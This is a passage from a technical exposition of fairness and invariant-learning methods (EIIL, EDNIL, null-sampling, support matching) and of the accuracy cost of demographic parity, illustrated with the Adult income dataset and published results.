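IRM requires an environment label for each person. Creager and colleagues' method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), finds environments in three steps.

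1. Train a reference model F₀ in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Give each person i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, one of two. Adjust these probabilities to maximise Σₑ |d/dw R̃ₑ(w·F₀) at w = 1|, where R̃ₑ = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(F₀(xᵢ), yᵢ).
3. Assign people to environments at random according to these probabilities, and train a new model with IRM.

Suppose the reference model uses only sex, and gives men a 94% probability of a high income and women 6%. The log-odds are +2.75 and −2.75. Each person contributes (predicted probability − Y) × log-odds to the derivative. A high-earning man contributes (0.94 − 1) × 2.75 = −0.17, as does a low-earning woman. A low-earning man or a high-earning woman contributes +2.59. These contributions cancel over the training set because 94% of the people in it are high-earning men or low-earning women.

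The derivatives are farthest from zero when one environment contains the people who fit the pattern and the other contains the exceptions. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the shortcut, this split violates invariance the most. Being a man then correlates with a high income in one environment and a low income in the other, so the penalty discourages the new model from using sex.

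| Adversarial step | What it reads | What it chooses | What the main model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing A | Z, or the prediction Ŷ | A guess of the person's group | Make the guess fail |
| ARL | Features and true label | A weight for each person | Improve on people with high weights |
| EIIL | The frozen model's predictions and the true label | A split into two environments | Make predictions that hold in both |

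Unlike EIIL, an adversary that predicts A needs group labels and directly penalises information about the group. EIIL's search also finishes before the new model starts training. Creager and colleagues tried alternating between updates to the two but saw no benefit.

### Accuracy on the reversed test set

All three models had the same two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
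|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% ± 0.5 | 31.1% ± 4.4 |
| ARL | 72.1% ± 3.6 | 61.3% ± 1.7 |
| EIIL | 69.7% ± 1.6 | 78.8% ± 1.4 |

Ordinary training was much less accurate than a coin toss at test time. ARL was almost twice as accurate as ordinary training, but stayed below the 65% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. EIIL was the only method to exceed 65%.

Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression on the original Adult data. Based on its true and false positive rates for men and women, it would be right for about 79% of the people in the confounded test set, if we ignore differences by race. EIIL thus did about as well as a model trained without confounded data.

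ARL's linear adversary may explain part of its shortfall. The shortcut fails for low-earning men and high-earning women. A score that adds a contribution from sex to one from income can rank either of these groups highest, but it cannot rank both above high-earning men and low-earning women. Creager and colleagues did not test a more flexible adversary on these data.

Their ablation, which removes one part of EIIL at a time, used separate runs:

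| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full EIIL | 68.7% ± 1.7 | 79.8% ± 1.1 |
| Inferred split, no IRM penalty | 78.6% ± 2.0 | 69.2% ± 2.8 |
| Random split, with IRM penalty | 94.7% ± 0.1 | 17.6% ± 1.6 |

The inferred split helps even without the penalty because IRM averages the loss within each environment and then weights the environments equally. If one environment holds 6% of the people, each person in it counts about 16 times as much as a person in the other. This reweighting accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training, and the penalty adds about ten points. With a random split, sex predicts income equally well in both environments, so the penalty has no difference to act on.

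The accuracies are optimistic because Creager and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the test set. They acknowledge that this would be impossible in practice, since the reversed data would not be available, but argue that the ranking of the methods still holds.

### Calibration by subgroup

A calibration curve shows what fraction of people with a given predicted probability are high earners. If the curves of two groups coincide, a prediction of 70% means the same for both. Creager and colleagues plotted the curves of the four subgroups on the training data. ARL's curves differed noticeably between subgroups, while EIIL's were closer together, though still noisy. The curves of EIIL's two inferred environments were also similar. On the test set, too, EIIL was better calibrated than ARL.

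A model can have matching calibration curves for men and women on the training data and still rely on sex. The shortcut model, which predicts a 94% probability of high income for every man and 6% for every woman, is perfectly calibrated for both. If a model's predictions depended on sex only through income, its two curves would be very different, because a man with a predicted probability of 50% would be far more likely to be a high earner in these data than a woman with the same prediction. Accuracy on the reversed test set is therefore better evidence that EIIL reduced the reliance on sex.

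### When the inferred split goes wrong

EIIL has no information about which associations will reverse, so it assumes that the reference model has relied on an unreliable one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that learning invariant features without known environments requires additional information or assumptions. The same training table could come from a world where the link between sex and income will reverse or from one where the link between education and income will.

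Creager and colleagues demonstrated the risk with images of handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit's shape, but the digit's colour matched the label 85% of the time in training and 10% at test. They also flipped some labels at random. With 25% flipped, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the reference model learned colour. EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy at test, compared with 13.8% for ordinary training. With fewer than 10% flipped, the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed while ordinary training did well.

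Adult-Confounded suits EIIL in this respect because sex predicts income better there than any other feature. In the original Adult data, a reference model uses a mix of sex, education, hours worked and other features, so the split may not isolate sex.

### EDNIL, which infers the split during training

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, tried to reduce this dependence on the reference model. Their method, EDNIL, trains a network with several output branches, or heads, each of which learns its own relation between features and income. A person probably belongs to the environment whose head predicts that person's income best:

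P(e | X, Y) = exp(−ℓₑ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−ℓₖ/τ),

where ℓₑ is the loss of head e for that person and the setting τ controls how sharp the assignment is. If two heads have losses of 0.1 and 1.1 and τ = 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

The network is trained with three losses. The first makes the heads specialise in different relations. The second keeps the environments independent of the income label, since otherwise the network could put high earners in one environment and low earners in the other. The third keeps the current IRM model's average loss similar across environments, so that the split does not separate people by features the model already uses reliably. The IRM model and the network train in turn, each using the other's latest results.

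Huang and colleagues built their own version of Adult-Confounded with slightly weaker associations. In its training set, 90% of men and 10% of women had high incomes. The researchers tested each model on three resampled test sets: one with the same shares, one with 50% high earners in every subgroup, and one with the shares reversed.

| Method | Same shares | Equal shares | Reversed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
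| Ordinary training | 92.4% | 66.8% | 40.7% |
| EIIL | 76.2% | 73.5% | 70.2% |
| EDNIL | 80.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| EDNIL without the label-independence loss | 91.8% | 66.7% | 41.3% |
| EDNIL without the loss based on the IRM model | 78.2% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| IRM with environments built from race, sex and income | 79.9% | 79.3% | 78.8% |

EDNIL came within 1.3 points of IRM on the reversed test without information about which columns were protected. Without the label-independence loss, EDNIL did no better than ordinary training. These results are more realistic than Creager and colleagues' because Huang and colleagues chose the settings using only held-out training data. This may be one reason EIIL scored lower here, at 70.2% on the reversed test, where predicting a low income for everyone would give 63%.

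Removing the shortcut lowered accuracy on only one of the three test sets. EDNIL was 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training where the association between sex and income stayed the same, 12.3 points more accurate where it disappeared and 36.8 points more accurate where it reversed. Huang and colleagues caution that EDNIL assumes a particular process generated the data, and real data may not follow it.

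### A split that leaves the labels alone

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) used Adult to build a different test. They trained on two thirds of the Black men and two thirds of the non-Black women, and tested on everyone else, including all non-Black men and Black women. They did not resample by income, so the shares of high earners in the training data stayed near 19% for Black men and 11% for non-Black women. Sex therefore cannot stand in for income as it does in Adult-Confounded. The test is difficult because the model must make predictions for subgroups absent from the training data.

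Lai and Wang show that IRM's penalty resembles total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall. They propose averaging the absolute size of the derivative over the environments and squaring the result, instead of squaring each derivative first. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, add an adversary that sets the strength of the penalty:

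min over F, max over Ψ: average loss + λ(Ψ, F) · (average |d/dw R(w·F)|)².

Here λ is the output of a small adversary network with weights Ψ, which takes the main model's weights as input. While the penalty is above zero, the adversary can always increase its objective by raising λ. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges if the steps shrink fast enough, but such steps would make training converge even if it had not found a good model.

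They repeated each experiment ten times and reported the mean accuracy and the accuracy in the worst environment:

| Method | Uses subgroup labels in training | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | No | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| ZIN, which infers environments from six numerical columns | No | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| ZIN with a learned λ | No | 83.5% | 81.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 82.6% | 80.5% |
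| IRM with the total-variation penalty | Yes | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| The same, with a learned λ | Yes | 84.4% | 82.0% |

Learning λ improved the total-variation method by about 1.4 points on both measures, somewhat more than the typical run-to-run variation of 0.7 to 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues do not report results for ordinary training, so the gain over a model with no penalty is unknown. EIIL had the lowest accuracy of all the methods they tested on Adult, possibly because these training data contain no shortcut strong enough for its reference model to expose.

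## Learning from a second dataset when some groups lack labels

About 6% of the training examples in Adult-Confounded are low-earning men or high-earning women, and the methods tested on it used these exceptions to learn to tell sex apart from income. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, studied training data with no such exceptions, in which every woman has a low income and every man a high one. Milder gaps occur in practice. For example, a mortgage lender has repayment data only for the people it has lent to, who may differ demographically from later applicants.

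### Why the labelled data are not enough

If Y = A for everyone in the training data, a model that predicts income and a model that predicts sex give the same answer for each person, so reweighting people cannot favour either model. Training against an adversary that guesses sex doesn't help either, since any representation that is independent of sex in these data is also independent of income. *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem "statistically intractable" without further data or several environments.

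Ordinary training then tends to learn whichever pattern is easier. On Adult this is probably sex, because the relationship column often reveals it, whereas even good models predict income with only about 85% accuracy. The standard test set has 8,087 people who fit the pattern (4,831 low-earning women and 3,256 high-earning men) and 8,194 who break it (590 high-earning women and 7,604 low-earning men). A model that had learned sex instead of income would classify 49.7% of the test set correctly and have a demographic parity gap of 100 points.

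### The mixing factor

To create training data with different degrees of confounding, Kehrenberg and colleagues set aside a random portion of the dataset and divided it into a matching part, where Y = A, and an opposing part, where Y ≠ A. A mixing factor η between 0 and 1 controls how much of each part goes into the training set:

- for η ≤ 0.5, the whole matching part and a fraction 2η of the opposing part;
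- for η > 0.5, the whole opposing part and a fraction 2(1 − η) of the matching part.

The table applies this rule to the counts from the standard test set. The real training sets came from a different random portion, but the proportions should be similar.

| η | Matching people | Opposing people | High earners among men | High earners among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,087 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
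| 0.1 | 8,087 | 1,639 | 68% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8,087 | 8,194 | 30% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 4,044 | 8,194 | 18% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1,617 | 8,194 | 8% | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 8,194 | 0% | 100% |

At η = 0.5, the training data are ordinary Adult data, with the usual gap in income between men and women. The association between sex and income disappears at about η = 0.73 and reverses above that. Men make up 40% of the training set at η = 0 and 93% at η = 1. The test set keeps Adult's ordinary proportions at every η.

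### Null-sampling

Kehrenberg and colleagues add a second dataset, the representative set, which should resemble the people the model will be used on. It records each person's features and sex but not their income. They argue that income labels are scarce, while demographic information is often available from sources such as censuses and electoral rolls. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train an encoder on the representative set, against an adversary that guesses sex.
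2. Encode the people in the labelled training set, and blank out the part of the representation that holds information about sex.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to predict income from the result.
4. Encode new people in the same way and apply the classifier.

The main version uses an invertible neural network as the encoder, so the input can be recomputed exactly from the representation and no information is lost. Training moves the information about sex into one part of the representation, Z_b, and leaves everything else in the other part, Z_u.

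Suppose sex is coded as +1 for men and −1 for women, and a person's weekly hours are 40 + 3 · sex + e, where e is the difference from the average for that sex. An invertible encoder could output

Z_b = sex and Z_u = hours − 40 − 3 · sex = e.

Running the encoder backwards recovers the hours as 40 + 3 · Z_b + Z_u. A man who works 48 hours and a woman who works 42 both have Z_u = 5. Null-sampling sets Z_b to zero before this step, which gives 45 hours for both.

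In the real network, training has to find this separation. With the adversary h reading only Z_u, the objective is

min over f, max over h: −(average of log p(X)) − λ · L_A.

Here p(X) is the probability density that the encoder assigns to a person's features. It is high when the numbers in Z look like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, after a correction for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the data. The p(X) term keeps the average of each number in Z near zero, which makes zero a natural replacement for Z_b. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary implements the second term.

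The output has the same form as the input, so a person can see what changed. In photographs of faces, the versions without gender often had different make-up, hair length or skin tone, which shows that the encoder had also removed traits correlated with gender.

Someone still has to choose the size of Z_b. If Z_b is too small, information about the protected attribute stays in Z_u, and if it is too large, it also takes in information the classifier needs. Kehrenberg and colleagues tested several sizes on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. With 5 or 10 numbers in Z_b, accuracy was 84% and the demographic parity gap was 12 points. With 3 numbers, accuracy was 60% and the gap was 63 points. With 50, accuracy was 68% and the gap was 27 points.

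A second version uses an autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce their input. The decoder also receives the person's sex, so the representation doesn't have to contain it. Null-sampling replaces this extra input with zeros. This version works less well when the protected attribute affects the features in ways that a simple label cannot describe, because the encoder then has to keep some information about the attribute to reconstruct the input well.

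### Adult results from η = 0 to η = 1

Most of Adult's columns are categorical, which invertible networks handle poorly, so Kehrenberg and colleagues first compressed the data with an ordinary autoencoder before passing it to the invertible network. The guarantee that no information is lost applies only after this compression. They trained a logistic regression on each representation and compared it with an ordinary neural network and with an earlier method that penalises information about the protected attribute in the labelled training data.

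They tested eleven values of η, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and published the results as graphs. Null-sampling generally had a smaller demographic parity gap than the two baselines across all values of η. Its accuracy matched or exceeded theirs when the training data were strongly confounded, but was lower at and near η = 0.5.

The penalty near 0.5 is unsurprising, since the training and test data then have nearly the same association between sex and income. At the extremes, hiding sex removes a misleading signal. Part of the advantage there also comes from the additional representative data, which the baselines did not have.

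The CelebA experiments, in which the models predicted whether a person was smiling, come with numbers:

| Method | η = 0: accuracy | η = 0: parity gap | η = 1: accuracy | η = 1: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-sampling, invertible network | 83% | 10 points | 82% | 33 points |
| Null-sampling, autoencoder | 82% | 5 points | 81% | 16 points |
| Ordinary network | 61% | 63 points | 67% | 75 points |
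| Penalty on gender information | 52% | 0 points | 51% | 8 points |

The last row confirms the argument about the labelled data. The penalty removed gender and nearly everything that could predict a smile, leaving accuracy close to the 52% or so that comes from always answering "not smiling".

The first row shows that gender was not fully hidden. Kehrenberg and colleagues trained the encoder once and used it for every η, so only the classifier's training data changed between the two columns. If Z had been independent of gender, no classifier trained on it could have had a parity gap. A gap of 33 points means that someone could guess gender from Z with a balanced accuracy of at least 66.5%. The small gap at η = 0 is therefore weak evidence that Z contains little information about gender. The same caution applies to Adult, where they measured the gap of only one classifier at each η.

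### How adversarial training goes wrong

Kehrenberg and colleagues name two familiar causes of failure. The encoder can defeat the current adversary without removing the information about sex, and the two networks can cycle without converging. A larger adversary does not prevent the cycling. In their view, neither does training the adversary to convergence before every encoder update, as Feng and colleagues did with their critic.

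Another option is to drop the adversary and train Z_b to predict sex, but Z_b may not absorb all the information about sex. Many columns are correlated with sex, and a model may need only a few of them to predict it. If Z_b contained the relationship column and predicted sex well from it, occupation and hours could remain in Z_u.

In the image experiments, they trained the encoder against several adversaries and occasionally restarted some from scratch, which makes it harder for the encoder to follow a cycle with any one adversary. With CelebA they used ten adversaries, each with a one-in-three chance of a restart after every pass through the data. On Adult, a single adversary with one hidden layer of 256 units was enough, and results improved when its input was the null-samples instead of Z_u.

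Even perfect training would leave another limitation. The adversary is not given income, so the encoder can hide sex in the population as a whole without making the representations of high-earning women similar to those of high-earning men. At η = 0, the classifier learns to identify high earners only from data on men, so how well it classifies women depends on that similarity.

### Support matching

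Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) considered two versions of Adult in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*. In one, the labelled data contain men at both income levels but only low-earning women. In the other, they contain no women. The second dataset, called the deployment set, includes men and women at both income levels but records neither sex nor income. Kehrenberg (2021) writes in *Learning with biased data* that the method handles less extreme gaps in the labelled data than null-sampling does, but needs no labels in the deployment set.

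When only high-earning women are missing, the labelled data include low-earning men, who are exceptions to the rule that men earn more. The shortcut is now to predict men's incomes from their features and give every woman a low income, which is correct for every woman in training. Hiding sex in the labelled data alone would remove this shortcut, but it would also make the income predictions less accurate because every high earner there is a man.

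Support matching therefore uses an adversary, called a discriminator, that guesses which dataset people come from instead of guessing their sex. It looks at a small set of people, called a bag, rather than at one person. Bags from the deployment set should contain equal numbers from all four combinations of sex and income. Bags from the labelled set follow the same plan, except that someone of the same income level takes the place of anyone from a missing group. The smallest possible bags look like this:

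| Deployment set | Labelled set without high-earning women | Labelled set without women |
|---|---|---|
| Low-earning man | Low-earning man | Low-earning man |
| Low-earning woman | Low-earning woman | Low-earning man |
| High-earning man | High-earning man | High-earning man |
| High-earning woman | High-earning man | High-earning man |

The first two columns differ only in that the deployment bag contains a high-earning woman where the labelled bag contains a second high-earning man. The encoder can make the bags indistinguishable by giving high-earning women the same representations as high-earning men. If a low-earning woman replaced the second man in the labelled bag, to keep the numbers of men and women equal, the encoder would have to make high-earning women resemble low-earning ones, and it would learn to hide income instead of sex.

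With L_R for the error in reconstructing people's features and L_D for the discriminator's loss in guessing the dataset, the core of the objective is

min over the encoder and decoder, max over the discriminator: L_R − λ · L_D.

As in null-sampling, a separate part of the representation holds information about sex so that the decoder can still reconstruct the features. The method is named after the support of a distribution, which is the set of values that can occur, regardless of frequency. *Adversarial Support Alignment* also matches supports instead of frequencies, but its discriminator judges one example at a time. In experiments with coloured digits, Kehrenberg and colleagues found that a discriminator that judged single examples instead of bags did little better than ordinary training.

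### What a perfect match would guarantee

Kehrenberg and colleagues prove that, if the match is exact, Z gives no information about sex at any income level where the labelled data lack a group. When only high-earning women are missing, the result applies only to high earners. Any classifier trained on Z then satisfies equal opportunity, but its false positive rates for men and women may differ. When all women are missing, the result applies to both income levels, so the classifier also satisfies equalized odds.

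The last step of the proof assumes equal numbers of men and women at each income level. This is false in Adult, where women are 15% of high earners. But equal opportunity requires only the previous step, which shows that, among high earners, knowing a person's representation does not change the probability that the person is a woman. This result holds whether that probability is 15% or 50%.

The proof requires that people with the same sex and income have the same distribution of features in both datasets. A random split of Adult satisfies this, but a lender's records might not. If the lender approved only applicants with long employment histories, the discriminator could use that trait to recognise the labelled bags, and the encoder would learn to hide employment history as well.

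When the labelled data include no women, the encoder could give low-earning women the representations of high-earning men, and high-earning women those of low-earning men. The discriminator could not tell the bags apart, but every prediction about women would be backwards. Kehrenberg and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to find simpler solutions to avoid this. In their experiments with digits, a few runs failed badly, apparently for this reason. The 2024 version rules out the problem by requiring every value of the protected attribute to appear somewhere in the labelled data, which on Adult would mean including at least some women.

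### Building balanced bags without labels

The deployment set has no labels identifying high-earning women, so the method first sorts everyone into four clusters. The clustering algorithm learns from the labelled groups and tries to find the remaining ones without labels. The method then builds each bag by drawing equal numbers of people from every cluster. The clusters don't have to be matched to particular groups, because the discriminator only needs bags with the right mixture.

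On Adult, the clustering assigned 69.7% of people to the correct group when high-earning women were missing from the labelled data and 60.4% when all women were missing. Low-earning men make up 47% of the standard test set, the largest share of any group, so assigning everyone to that group would be correct for almost half. High-earning women, the group that matters most, are only 3.6% of the people, so the clustering could misplace all of them and still reach 69.7%. The lower accuracy when all women are missing is plausible, since the labelled data then contain no examples of how women differ from men.

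The bags for Adult held 32 people. A balanced bag has eight high-earning women, but a random bag from the deployment set would contain 1.2 on average, and 31% would contain none. High earners would also make up about a quarter of a random bag, compared with half of a labelled bag. The discriminator could use this difference to identify the dataset, which would push the encoder to remove information about income.

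Kehrenberg and colleagues compared deployment bags filled using the true groups, using clusters, and at random. In both versions of Adult, accuracy was highest with the true groups, next highest with clusters and lowest with random bags. When all women were missing, clusters worked almost as well as the true groups and gave slightly better fairness results. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that balance matters less here because two groups are missing, and finding either one is enough to identify a deployment bag.

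All these results and those of the baselines varied considerably between runs. Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, because models reach at most about 85% accuracy on Adult, some people's records are much more informative than others, and a different random split changes which records the classifier learns from. As with null-sampling, they published the Adult results as graphs, without a table of accuracies. The ranking of the three kinds of bag is therefore better supported than the size of any improvement.

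The method worked much more reliably on digits. In one experiment, the labelled data had 2s in both purple and green but only green 4s, and the clustering was 96% accurate. Accuracy on the worse-performing colour averaged 98.5% with clusters, 99.4% with the true groups and 95% with random bags, compared with 51% for ordinary training. Clusters sometimes did worse than random bags on CelebA, where they identified the missing group poorly and the natural proportions were already fairly even. Adult's proportions are much less even, so clustering can help more there, even when it is inaccurate.

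### Why the test set has four equal groups

The shortcut barely lowers a model's score on Adult's usual test set, because so few of the women in it have high incomes. Balancing the test set can correct this, and Kehrenberg and colleagues did so by making all four combinations of sex and income equally large. They had considered equalising only the numbers of men and women at each income level, which would have left low earners far more numerous than high earners. They rejected this because a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be about as accurate as the baselines and perfectly fair.

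The counts that Zhang and colleagues published for their ordinary logistic regression show how much the choice changes the scores:

| Model | Ordinary test set | Men and women equal at each income level | Four equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income for everyone | 76.4% | 89.1% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 86.0% | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| The same for men, low income for every woman | 84.8% | 88.5% | 63.5% |

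The shortcut lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on the ordinary test set and by 13.2 points with four equal groups. A user would not see the accuracies in the last column in the general population, because high-earning women count about seven times as much in that column as they do in the ordinary data. Balancing by discarding people adds no high-earning women, so the sampling error in their results remains. That error adds to the variation between runs when each run uses a different split.

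### How realistic the assumptions are

Both methods need a second dataset that represents the people the model will be used on. In the Adult experiments, a random split provides one. Kehrenberg and colleagues also tested null-sampling on coloured digits with an unrepresentative second dataset, training the encoder on coloured letters, items of clothing and Japanese characters instead of digits. Accuracy fell for both versions. The invertible network left some colour in the images but mostly preserved the shapes, while the autoencoder sometimes turned one digit into another. Using a census from another country or decade as the second dataset might cause similar problems on Adult, but they did not test this.

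Null-sampling also assumes that sex and income are almost unrelated in the representative set and the test set, which is not true of Adult. Their mutual information is 0.025 in the standard test set, compared with 0.67 in the matching part alone, so the association is far weaker than in training. But 0.025 still corresponds to a difference of 19 percentage points between the shares of men and women with high incomes, and an encoder that hides sex completely must also remove this real difference. The accuracy of null-sampling at η = 0 therefore combines a gain from removing the false shortcut with a loss from removing a true association, and the experiment cannot separate them.

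In principle, support matching avoids this conflict because it compares people of the same income level, which leaves the difference in base rates alone. But it depends on knowing how many groups to look for. When Kehrenberg and colleagues used six or eight clusters of digits instead of the correct four, results got worse. The extra clusters mostly split the group without labels, which then appeared too often in the deployment bags and made those bags identifiable. They suggest taking the number of groups from census data. On Adult, though, the number also depends on which attributes someone chooses to protect. Sex and income give four groups, and adding race as a binary attribute gives eight, some of them very small. A clustering algorithm can easily miss a small group and find a larger but less meaningful one instead.

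Tuning is also difficult because the missing groups have no labelled data. Kehrenberg and colleagues chose their settings by how well the two datasets matched, how accurately the decoder reconstructed people's features and how accurate the predictions were on labelled data. This is more realistic than tuning on the test set, but none of these measures can confirm that the model predicts high-earning women's incomes correctly.

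In the 2024 version, Kehrenberg and colleagues replaced Adult with newer census data from Florida. The task was to predict whether a person was employed, and the labelled data contained no employed people with a disability. With balanced bags, the method was about as accurate overall as a robust classifier that had the second dataset's labels. But they balanced the bags using the true groups, which would be unavailable in practice. The evidence that support matching works on census data without labels in the second dataset therefore still comes from the noisy Adult experiments.

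## The accuracy lost when groups have different base rates

On ordinary Adult data, the difference in income between men and women is real, so demographic parity forces some errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In the standard test set, the base rates are 30.0% for men and 10.9% for women, a difference of 19.1 points.

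### The proof in two steps

For group a, let bₐ be the base rate, rₐ the share of the group predicted to have a high income and eₐ the share of the group that the model gets wrong. The first step is

eₐ ≥ |rₐ − bₐ|.

False positives and false negatives offset each other in the predicted share of high earners, so the predicted share rₐ can equal the true share bₐ even if the model is wrong about many people. But the two shares can't differ by more than the group's error rate. If 30% of men have high incomes and the model predicts high incomes for only 20%, it must have wrongly predicted low incomes for at least 10% of all men.

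The second step is the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from one base rate to the other by way of the two predicted shares gives

|b₁ − b₀| ≤ |b₁ − r₁| + |r₁ − r₀| + |r₀ − b₀|.

By the first step, the first and last terms on the right are at most e₁ and e₀. The middle term is the demographic parity gap. Therefore

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| − (demographic parity gap).

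When the gap is zero, this becomes the bound for exact parity. The earlier example of ten men and ten women, with base rates of 40% and 20%, reaches it exactly. The model that selects three people from each group makes one mistake about a man and one about a woman, so each group has an error rate of 10%, and the two rates add up to 20 points.

At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 9.5 points on Adult. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so the bound holds for every encoder and classifier, and collecting more data or columns does not lower it. In an extended version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) also cover attributes with more than two values, such as race, which has five categories in Adult. The minimum error then has no simple formula, but a linear program can compute it.

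### A predictor that knows every income

A hypothetical oracle classifier has access to the true income of all 16,281 people in the test set but must satisfy demographic parity. It can predict high income for any share of people, provided the share is the same in every group, and it makes only the errors needed to reach that share.

| Share predicted high in both groups | Error rate, men | Error rate, women | Error rate, everyone |
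|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0% | 0% | 19.1% | 6.4% |
| 20.4% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10.9% | 19.1% | 0% | 12.7% |

The two groups' error rates add up to 19.1 points in every row, but the overall error rate doubles from the first row to the last because there are twice as many men as women. The most accurate choice is to leave the men's predictions unchanged and predict a high income for 1,035 women who do not have one. Therefore, no predictor that satisfies parity on these data can be more than 93.6% accurate.

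Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound gives the groups equal weight, whatever their size, so the overall error rate can be small even when the minority's is large. In the first row, all the errors are on women. If the test set had equal numbers of men and women, the minimum overall error rate would be 9.5%. The same calculation gives the 71% limit on training accuracy in Adult-Confounded, where the base rates differ by 88 points.

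### What the bound leaves open for ordinary models

The ordinary logistic regression of Zhang and colleagues has an accuracy of 86.0%, far below the oracle's limit. Its error rates are 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men, which add up to 24.5 points, more than the bound of 19.1. The bound therefore does not rule out a model that satisfies parity and makes no more mistakes than this one.

Zhao and Gordon's own experiment on Adult has the same feature. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 units, with and without an adversary that predicted sex from the last hidden layer. They used the version of the data without missing values, in which the base rates differ by 19.6 percentage points. The last column of the table gives their bound, calculated from the parity gap in each row.

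| Adversary weight λ | Error rate, everyone | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Parity gap | Smallest sum the bound permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points | 8.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points | 16.4 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points | 16.8 points |

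As Zhao and Gordon say, the results are consistent with their theory, since errors rise as the gap closes. But the sum of the errors is always at least 13 points above the minimum the bound allows, so the bound did not require any of the increase. Between λ = 5 and λ = 50, the network lost another 3.5 points of accuracy and closed the gap by only 0.4 points. That loss looks like a result of poor training rather than of parity. At λ = 50, the network was wrong about roughly 12% of women, slightly more than if it had predicted a low income for all of them.

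The paper also has a more encouraging theorem, which limits how far the two groups' error rates can differ when a representation hides sex well. The limit includes the errors that even the best predictor for each group would make. These errors are large on Adult, so the theorem guarantees little there. The difference between the groups' error rates stayed between 10.6 and 11.6 percentage points at every λ.

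### Where an ordinary model's loss comes from

An ordinary model loses accuracy under parity because it has to make predictions that it considers unlikely to be right. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, worked out which predictions to change. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule predicts a high income for everyone whose probability of one is above 1/2. Under demographic parity, the most accurate rule still uses a cut-off, but a different one for each group:

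men: P(Y=1 | X, A=1) > 1/2 + t/(2p₁),  women: P(Y=1 | X, A=0) > 1/2 − t/(2p₀).

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of men and women in the population. One raises t from zero until the parity gap is as small as required.

Predictions change only for people whose probability of a high income lies between 1/2 and their group's new cut-off. If a woman has a 40% probability of a high income, predicting a low income is wrong 40% of the time and predicting a high one is wrong 60% of the time, so changing her prediction from low to high adds 0.2 expected errors. At a probability of 49%, the change adds only 0.02. The oracle's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so each change adds a full error. The bound therefore describes the oracle's loss exactly but provides little information about an uncertain model's loss.

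The cut-off moves further for the smaller group because each person is a larger fraction of that group. Changing one woman's prediction on Adult closes the gap twice as much as changing one man's, so it justifies twice the loss in accuracy. With t = 0.1, the men's cut-off rises to 57.5% and the women's falls to 35%.

The accuracy lost to parity therefore depends on how many people have probabilities close to 1/2. The counts that Zhang and colleagues published give an upper bound on this loss. Their ordinary model predicted a high income for 25.4% of men and 8.2% of women. To close this gap without changing its predictions for men, it would have to predict a high income for about 932 more women. If these women were picked at random from those predicted to have low incomes, about 5% of them would actually have high incomes, and accuracy would fall by 5.1 points, to 80.9%. Picking the women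 with the highest probabilities first would reduce accuracy by less.

Zeng and colleagues measured the loss on artificial data for which they could calculate the best possible rule. One group made up 70% of the population and had a base rate of 70%, compared with 40% in the other group. The best accuracy was 78.2% when the groups' positive prediction rates could differ by 30 points, 77.2% with a gap of 20, 75.5% with 10 and 73.5% with none. Each further ten-point reduction in the gap lowered accuracy by more than the last, because the best rule first changes the predictions that sacrifice the least accuracy. The base-rate bound does not require the total loss of 4.7 points, since an oracle that knew every label could have reached 91% under parity, but even the best possible rule without that knowledge incurs it.

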